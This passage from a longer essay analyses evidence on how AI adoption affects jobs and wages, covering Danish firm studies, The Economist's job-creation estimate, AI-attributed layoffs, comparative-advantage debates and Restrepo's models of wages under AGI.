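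Work itself had changed more. At workplaces that encouraged or supported chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, and 85% of all users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Young Danes had also lost ground in exposed occupations, as young workers had in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which weakens the case that AI caused it.

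AI may reduce hiring at firms that don't use it if they lose customers to firms that do. Comparing the two groups would miss this effect or even make AI look good for jobs. The data also end before AI agents could do long pieces of work.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, follows firms for almost another year and finds lower employment at those that adopted AI. It estimates how many people firms that first used AI in 2023 would have employed if they had kept growing as they did in 2021 and 2022. Compared with firms that reported no AI use, adopters were 6% further below their estimate after two years and about 11% further below it by late 2025. The shortfall was about 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others. Again, it came from less hiring rather than layoffs, and wages didn't change.

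The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose headcount ended up about 15% below trend. Large adopters kept their headcount on trend but moved people out of exposed occupations. A firm of 20 people often has no other department to move a clerk to.

The two Danish studies disagree about the first two years. Part of the reason may be that Humlum and Vestergaard rely on workers' reports of what their employers encourage, while Bonin and colleagues use firms' answers to an official survey. Projecting each firm's past growth forward may also exaggerate the fall. A firm that grew by 5% a year as Denmark came out of the pandemic and by 2% a year afterwards would be 8% below its old path after three years of slower growth, with or without AI. Comparing it with other firms corrects for this only if their growth slowed just as much, but the firms that adopt new technology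 early are often the ones that had been growing fastest.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. They calculate that adoption explains only about a quarter of the job losses associated with exposure across industries. The rest arises because exposed industries have more shrinking firms of every kind. Total Danish employment has barely changed so far.

### The estimate of a million new jobs

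The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, from September 2026, estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. The million is the sum of two estimates:

| Group of workers | Jobs above trend | What "trend" means |
|---|---|---|
| Five industries that build and equip data centres, since 2023 | 320,000 | Growth of construction and manufacturing in general |
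| Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, since 2022 | 730,000 | Growth of professional employment in general |

Both estimates attribute to AI all or most of the difference between a fast-growing group and a slower one. For the professionals that is doubtful, because jobs for software developers and data scientists were growing faster than other professional jobs long before ChatGPT. If these occupations had five million workers in 2022 and would have grown 2 percentage points a year faster than other professions without an AI boom, that alone would have added 400,000 jobs over four years, more than half of the 730,000. Many of the additional developers also write ordinary software. The Economist accepts that AI didn't create all of these jobs.

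Counts of particular job titles give some support to The Economist's overall estimate. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, used online career histories to estimate that about 1% of professional jobs, or around a million, would not exist without AI. LinkedIn counts about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025. These figures overlap with The Economist's, so adding them together would count some jobs twice. They also include people who moved from similar work, such as a head of data who became head of AI, and whose old jobs may not have been filled.

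The larger problem is that The Economist measures gains and losses differently. It counts gains as employment above trend but losses as announced layoffs, which leave out jobs that employers decided not to fill. The article reports that employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants since January 2023. If each group had three million workers, roughly its size in official counts, the two falls come to 750,000 jobs. That is nearly four times the 200,000 layoffs, without counting the jobs these occupations would have added had they grown at the average rate.

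AI did not cause all 750,000 job losses or create all 730,000 new jobs. Secretarial work had been shrinking for decades, and companies have moved many call centres abroad. But if job losses are counted by the same method as job gains, the ratio of five jobs created for each one destroyed no longer holds, and the net result could be close to zero.

The Economist also mentions a third source of jobs, which it doesn't include in the million. Between 2023 and 2025, employment rose by about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market-research analysts, compared with about 2.5% nationally. Elastic demand for cheaper services would have this effect. But these two occupations were chosen because they grew, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

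### Building data centres and running them

The 320,000 jobs in construction and equipment are the easiest to connect with AI. American spending on AI infrastructure is about $500 billion a year above its 2022 level. Data-centre construction is running at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. In the year to June 2026, hourly pay rose by almost 8% among electrical contractors and more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing, which suggests that employers were short of workers.

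That shortage also means not all of the jobs are additional. With unemployment near 4%, an electrician who wires a data centre has often left another building project, which then has to wait. Some of the 320,000 would have had work anyway, perhaps in another industry and for less pay.

Construction employment depends on how much a country is building at the time, so it falls when building slows, while the jobs operating finished sites remain. Suppose, using invented figures, that each data centre needs 1,000 builders for two years and then 100 permanent staff, and that companies start ten a year. From the second year the industry employs 20,000 builders, but each year's new centres add only 1,000 permanent jobs. If companies stop after starting 50 centres, the 20,000 building jobs are gone once the last centre is finished, and 5,000 permanent jobs remain.

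Construction adds new jobs only while it is growing. If companies keep starting ten centres a year, the number of builders stays at 20,000. To keep adding building jobs at the recent pace, spending would have to keep rising. Electricians can also work on power grids and factories, and The Economist notes that some of the 320,000 already do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects utilities to grow faster than any other large sector until 2035.

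About 70% of the million jobs are professional ones, which don't end when a building is finished. They still depend partly on the investment boom, because many are at AI companies that spend their investors' money. Some of the work, such as labelling data for training AI, may also be relatively easy to automate.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

American companies announced an average of 16,000 AI-related job cuts a month in the first part of 2026, according to the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is about 1% of the 1.7 million workers employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and executives can seem forward-looking to investors by blaming AI for cuts they needed to make anyway.

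Fortune (2026) reports the argument that companies cut jobs to pay for AI, and that the AI doesn't do the work of the people who left. Amazon announced 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, while its capital spending rose from $53 billion in 2023 to $133 billion in 2025, with $200 billion planned for 2026. The cuts can't have paid for much of this spending. If each job cost Amazon $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $67 billion increase planned for 2026. They may still have helped Amazon reassure shareholders who worried about the spending.

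The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) finds that some layoffs follow automation, but others free up cash for AI or undo pandemic over-hiring. *AI & Jobs*, by the workers' campaign group TechEquity, says companies have admitted these other reasons in earnings calls and financial filings, often in the same quarter as they cited AI to journalists. It does not estimate how many layoffs this describes.

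Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect. According to SIEPR, human-resources executives say that AI mostly leads them to merge roles or leave them unfilled, which doesn't count as a layoff. This fits the American payroll records and the Danish central bank's study, which both show that the fall came from reduced hiring. Counting layoffs therefore misses the main way AI seems to be reducing jobs, even if companies are honest about their reasons.

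Unemployment claims measure job loss without relying on company announcements. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow job loss in occupations affected by AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by the same team, which found suggestive evidence that exposed workers with degrees were more likely to lose their jobs. If that holds up, layoffs matter more than the payroll study implies. Claims data miss graduates who were never hired, since they usually haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

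Workers report much larger numbers. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, and about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

Among roughly 160 million American workers, the 3% who feel they have lost a job to AI would be nearly 5 million people, about 25 times the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. The 6% who feel they have gained from it would be nearly 10 million, about ten times The Economist's estimate of new jobs. Neither figure is credible as a count. The 3% is fewer than 40 respondents, about as many as weren't sure, so a few careless answers would change it a lot. Workers also seldom know why their employer let them go. The survey does suggest that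 more people feel they have gained from AI than feel they have lost a job to it.

### How large an effect could stay hidden

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI reduced the growth of American payrolls by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Its economists found job losses in occupations where AI mainly replaces workers and gains in those where it mainly helps them. The net loss adds up to about 192,000 jobs over the year, or about 0.1% of the labour force.

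The Economist's figures instead imply a net gain of 800,000 jobs (a million created minus 200,000 layoffs) in a little over three years, or roughly 20,000 a month. The two estimates are about 36,000 jobs a month apart. The Labor Department's latest corrections for September and October averaged 39,000 a month, so the gap between the estimate that AI has created jobs so far and the estimate that it has destroyed them is about as large as one routine revision to the data.

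Four years of figures therefore rule out a net loss of several million American jobs, but not a net loss or gain of a few hundred thousand a year. They also do not rule out serious harm to a group as small as young people in commercial offices. Esposito and Zhang describe delays in recording new work, which add to the uncertainty.

New technology also takes time to show up in the figures. The American payroll study ends in June 2026, when many firms had only recently begun to use AI agents. In Denmark, the firms that adopted AI in 2023 were 6% below their expected size after two years and 11% below it less than a year later. Only 15% of Danish firms used AI in 2023, but 43% did by 2025. If small firms among the later adopters also end up 15% below trend, and they employ a tenth of all Danish workers, total employment would be 1.5% lower than otherwise by about 2028, which would be hard to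 miss. But early adopters are seldom typical, so later ones may see different results.

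## Whether people would get the new work

When machines took over farm work and later factory work, the new jobs went to people because machines couldn't do them. Economists who expect the same pattern with AI usually assume this will happen again. But AI may be able to learn a new task as fast as a person can.

### How long a new task stays with people

People have worked for decades under many of the job titles that the census added in the twentieth century. Suppose that new kinds of work equal to 1% of all jobs appear every year, and that machines eventually take over each kind. If that takes 40 years, 40% of workers do work invented in the past 40 years, but if it takes five years, only 5% do work invented in the past five. If AI can do each new task before any firm hires a person for it, nobody is hired for new work, even though people think of new things to make and sell just as often.

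Short-lived work is also a poor reason to retrain. If AI takes over a task in five years, someone who spends the first two training for it gets at most three years of pay from it.

Seb Krier of Google DeepMind expects people and AI to keep working together for another 10 to 20 years, a period some call the cyborg era. He argues that machines now do almost everything people did in ancient times, yet people have more wants and problems than ever. *And once they take our jobs*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this but points out that new problems create jobs for people only if people can still compete with AI at solving them. Its author expects workers to have to change jobs repeatedly and unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of the period. Both time spans are personal judgements.

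### Comparative advantage

People may not have to be better than AI to keep their jobs. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because he can't make deals while he is typing. Noah Smith uses this textbook example in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026.

His main example is a doctor. One unit of computing power, or compute, produces $1,000 of value if AI uses it for a one-hour medical appointment and $2,000 if AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. Suppose she would produce only $10 as an engineer. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor tries engineering, they produce $1,010 together. If they swap, they produce $2,200.

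The AI is five times as good as the doctor at medicine but 200 times as good at engineering. It would give up $2,000 of engineering to see the patient, while she would give up $10. The doctor therefore has a comparative advantage in medicine, although the AI is better at both.

The argument holds only if AI is scarce in a way that people are not. If there were a second unit of compute with no better use, the AI could do the engineering and see the patient too. Smith himself claims only that people could always have well-paid work if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, though critics often read him as promising that they will.

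### What happens to pay when compute gets cheaper

Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but not how much they earn. In the example, compute costs $2,000 a unit because an engineering firm will pay that much. As companies build more compute, they run out of engineering work worth $2,000 a unit and put the next unit to a less valuable use, so the price falls.

The doctor's pay then depends on what the patient could get from AI for the same money. If a short AI session can replace a full appointment with her, a fifth of an AI appointment gives the patient the same $200 of value. If the patient needs one full appointment, the doctor has to compete with an AI appointment worth $1,000.

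| Price of a unit of compute | Most the doctor can charge if a fifth of an AI appointment will do | Most she can charge if the patient needs one full appointment |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | $0 |
| $100 | $20 | $0 |
| $10 | $2 | $0 |

When compute costs $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the doctor can charge at most $100. At $800, the patient does as well with the AI as with a doctor who works for free. The doctor would then have to find other work, where the lower quality of what she does matters less.

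In the bottom row, even the doctor whose patients accept short AI sessions earns $80 for a 40-hour week. She has a job, and the theory of comparative advantage still holds, but nobody in a rich country can live on $80 a week.

Pay can also fall while the price of compute stays the same, if AI needs less compute to do the same work. If an appointment takes a tenth of a unit at $2,000 a unit, the doctor can charge at most $40. AI has become more efficient very quickly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report in *Discussion*, a commentary on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

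Smith replies that comparative advantage will still matter however abundant AI becomes. More AI makes a society richer, so people want more from AI, and demand for its most valuable uses pushes up the price of compute. He is right that the price need not fall to zero, but how far it falls depends on whether supply grows faster than demand, and comparative advantage does not determine that.

As evidence that compute will stay scarce, Smith points out that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. But computing can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. If a factory costs twice as much and its chips do four times as much, computing costs half as much. In the data that Thompson and colleagues cite, microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Computing kept getting cheaper, but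 the slowdown gives Smith's argument some support.

Low pay would matter less if prices fell too. A commenter on LessWrong suggests that the outcome depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. If a doctor's wage fell, software and medical advice would probably become cheap too. Food, housing and electricity might not, because they need land and energy that data centres also use.

Smith compares this with what happened to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but took up urban land and people's time. Once motor vehicles arrived, there were better uses for both. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people could be in the same position. He expects governments to prevent this, and in 2026 he described his essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres.

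### When hiring a person costs more than it saves

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?), Steve Newman objects that Smith's case is political, no longer economic, once it relies on governments to keep people fed. Newman also doubts that people would find work even at very low pay, because many jobs involve valuable materials that a less capable worker would waste.

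Suppose a laboratory worker handles $1,000 of materials an hour and spoils 3% of them, while an AI system spoils 1%. The worker wastes $20 more an hour. If the AI costs $50 an hour to run, the laboratory can pay the worker up to $30 an hour. If the AI costs $15, the worker would have to pay the laboratory $5 an hour to be worth employing. Scarce compute therefore still protects the worker by keeping the AI expensive, but the wage falls to zero once the AI's cost drops to $20 an hour.

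Newman adds that finding a worker, agreeing a price and explaining the job may take longer than having the AI do it. He also expects the tasks in which people have a comparative advantage to change too quickly for them to retrain. A commenter replied that AI would be too expensive for ordinary work because its owners would earn far more from using it in fields such as fusion research. This reply relies on Smith's condition, which no longer holds once there is enough compute for the research and the laboratory.

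### Oks's February essay

David Oks made a related case in February 2026 in *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*, which *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes at length. Oks also calls his argument comparative advantage, but his test is whether people and AI together produce more than AI alone. He says they do in software, partly because someone has to tell the AI what the company and its customers want. He adds that firms advertised more jobs for software engineers in the year after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

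A worker can pass this test and still earn almost nothing. If AI produces $1,000 an hour by itself and $1,003 with a person's help, the firm will pay that person at most $3 an hour. Smith's argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on people and AI working together.

The best-known reply on LessWrong, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, accepts that people and AI often do better together today. It objects that Oks uses this to tell ordinary people not to worry, because that advantage doesn't show how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will own the AI. When manufacturing moved to China, world output kept growing, but the losses fell heavily on American factory workers.

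Oks also relies on elastic demand. The reply gives the example of video, which employs about 430,000 people in the United States. Cheap AI video will certainly mean more video, but one person with a good idea may be able to make what used to require a director, an editor and a sound designer.

Oks's last argument is that people will use the wealth from AI to invent jobs somewhere between work and leisure, as they have since the first farmers produced more than they needed. The reply points out that workers who left farms and factories moved into jobs that required more thinking, the kind of work AI now does. The reply's figures for the fall in entry-level hiring are weaker evidence, because they include technology firms' cutbacks after the pandemic.

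### Customers who want a person

Customers could protect some jobs by insisting that a person do the work. According to Silicon Continent, Alex Imas expects people to spend the money they save on AI-made goods on teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance, where they are partly paying for the person. American spending has shifted similarly before. Agriculture employed 40% of workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today, partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

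In experiments, Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people pay extra for something others can't have, and Imas and Graelin Mandel found that this premium halves when a machine made the thing. The result suggests that people value rare goods more when humans make them, but it is weak evidence about hotels or childcare, where customers seldom pay for exclusivity.

Whether this spending can support everyone's wages depends on how much richer AI makes people and what share of their income they spend on human work. Suppose workers now earn $60 of every $100 of income. If AI raises total income tenfold and people spend 10% of it on human work, workers earn $100, more than today even though their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%. If people spend only 3%, workers earn $30, half of what they earn now.

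*And once they take our jobs* doubts that demand for human services could employ nearly everyone, because few people might have money to spend and AI could offer them alternatives. If most income goes to a small number of AI owners, they would have to buy an enormous number of haircuts and music lessons to keep nearly everyone else employed. Wider ownership of AI would therefore help keep people in work as well as raise their incomes.

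Customers may also care less than they now think about whether a human does the work. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never tires, and asks whether people would still insist on a human one. Thompson and colleagues reply that sport would lose its point without human struggle, which is convincing for athletes, but few people earn a living from sport.

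### People who take responsibility

Some jobs may survive because somebody has to make a decision and answer for it. Garicano's example is an electrician and a plumber who both need the same wall on the same day. Their contracts don't cover this conflict, so a manager decides.

Garicano concludes that AI won't cause mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition, although labour's share of income may fall. He thinks more people will work in these roles and in strong bundles than in the services Imas lists.

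Much of the work that requires authority consists of settling disputes between employees, such as those between marketing and engineering. A firm without employees would have no such disputes, and one director might be enough to answer for everything it does. Authority would protect many jobs only if the law required a person to approve each decision, as it does when a doctor has to sign a prescription.

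Oks concedes that he doesn't know why such firms would need people, and he suspects that by then everyone will have quite different concerns. He may be right, but that doesn't explain how people would earn a living. His February argument therefore covers the period in which people still improve on what AI does alone, and he doesn't claim to know how long that will last.

### Organisations that change slowly

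Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They see a growing gap between how well AI does tasks with checkable results and how well it does open-ended ones.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the reasoning behind an earlier version of this view. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and firms and lawmakers then change their procedures and rules. Each stage needs feedback from the next, so inventors can't get far ahead of users. The technology behind Waymo's driverless cars, for example, goes back about 20 years.

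The pace of job losses matters greatly to workers. If AI eventually removes 40% of America's 160 million jobs, 64 million jobs would go. Over 20 years, that would be about 270,000 a month, adding 16% to the 1.7 million people whom employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Over five years, it would be nearly 1.1 million a month, adding 63%.

However, slow change helps workers only if they have other work to move to. New firms don't have to wait for old ones to reorganise, and AI can speed up reorganisation by writing new procedures and connecting old software. The LessWrong reply to Oks predicts that organisational friction will protect workers well until about 2029 and much less between 2030 and 2034. Those dates come from the author's own modelling and deserve little weight, but even a much longer delay would not determine whether people or AI end up doing the work.

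### Models in which AI can do everything

Some economists skip the transition and ask what people would earn if AI could do all work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that people know how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute then grows without limit. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

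He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work. Crafts, hospitality and design are probably supplementary, because people would value more of them but could manage without. In his model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

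This limits how far comparative advantage can protect jobs. In Smith's example, compute goes to engineering and people do medicine. As compute grows, society has more engineering but the same number of doctors' hours, so appointments become scarce and expensive. Eventually a company earns more by moving some compute into medicine. From then on, doctors compete directly with AI, and the cost of compute limits what they can charge.

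In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage is the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute needed to do the same work. Wages don't fall to zero, because a person who does a task frees compute for other uses. People in supplementary work that AI hasn't taken over earn less than it would cost to automate their work, since otherwise firms would automate it. A job can therefore stay human because it pays too little for automation to be worthwhile.

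Wages also stop growing with the economy, because the price of compute settles at a fixed level. If machines have as much computing capacity as all workers' brains together, workers receive at most half of income. Their maximum share falls to about 9% if machines have ten times as much capacity and about 1% if they have 100 times as much, though pay per worker stays the same. Restrepo puts a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and the world's computers at about 10²¹. At the lower estimate for the brain, computing capacity would have to grow 40,000-fold to match the brains of four billion workers, which would take about 15 years if it doubled every year.

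Restrepo expects average wages to be higher in this economy than before AGI. Thompson and colleagues are less sure, because the gain is measured against an economy with no automation, and today's economy is already partly automated. They add that scarce materials could still limit growth, and that AI's owners might gain enough political power to stop workers being paid what they contribute.

They expect a slow transition, because many tasks cost far more with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computers could already do by interpreting images, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Their other evidence is out of date. In 2025 the best AI system had scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles on which people average 62%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%,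 according to the test's makers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Restrepo's model leaves out ordinary capital such as land and buildings. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) includes it in a simple formula, Y = A × F(K, L + M). Output Y depends on technology A, on ordinary capital K, and on workers L and machines M added together, because the machines can do anything people can. If F is the square root of K × (L + M) and each worker earns what they add to output, the results are:

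| Technology | Ordinary capital | Workers | Machines | Output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 800 | 1.00 | 12.5% |

Pay halves when machines multiply faster than ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment. It recovers when ordinary capital catches up, and doubles if AI also improves technology. But if much of the ordinary capital is land, which can't be increased, pay may never recover. In every case, workers' share of output falls and stays low.

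Korinek and Suh model the path to this point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In Smith's summary, people's wages can rise enormously as long as a few tasks remain that only they can do. Once machines take over the last task, people no longer make the machines more productive but do the same work less well, so wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero. The same sudden drop occurs in the ten-task job, but here it affects the whole economy.

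How far wages would fall is in dispute. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* rejects Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would settle at a low level, arguing that theory alone can't show where they would settle. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds that wages rise in the most straightforward models, for the same reason that Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone, but accepts that wages might fall to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers can keep a lasting share of income if some physical tasks stay with people, since movement that people find easy is often hard for machines. This protects people only while robots remain expensive or clumsy.

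Restrepo also models two kinds of transition, which Fortune (2026) describes. If compute is the bottleneck, wages change gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If better algorithms are the bottleneck, pay drops suddenly for workers whose tasks AI learns, while others earn a large temporary premium. Fortune cites the high pay of electricians and plumbers as an example of the second pattern. Their pay is weak evidence that this transition has begun, because the data-centre building boom would raise it anyway.

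### Forecasts

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, 2026).

Some of the most alarming forecasts come from people who run AI companies. In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and he was still making the forecast a year later. Silicon Continent reports that he named finance, consulting, law and technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has said AI will fully automate most tasks in jobs such as law and accounting within 12 to 18 months. His forecast is about tasks, so it could come true without half of those jobs disappearing.

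Both men know more than most people about what their companies are building, and both gain if customers and investors believe that AI can replace staff. Amodei's "up to half" would also be hard to prove wrong, because any smaller loss would fit it. As a rough comparison, young Americans' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 11% between late 2022 and June 2026, or about 3% a year. To reach half its 2022 level by mid-2030, it would have to fall about 13% a year from then on, four times as fast.

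A Forecasting Research Institute panel expects a broader milestone much later. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

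These dates don't contradict Amodei, because AI reaches the panel's milestone only when it has mastered the hardest of these occupations, and entry-level office jobs could disappear long before that. The dates also aren't forecasts of when firms would replace people. That could happen later because of cost and law, or earlier because firms often accept work that is good enough.
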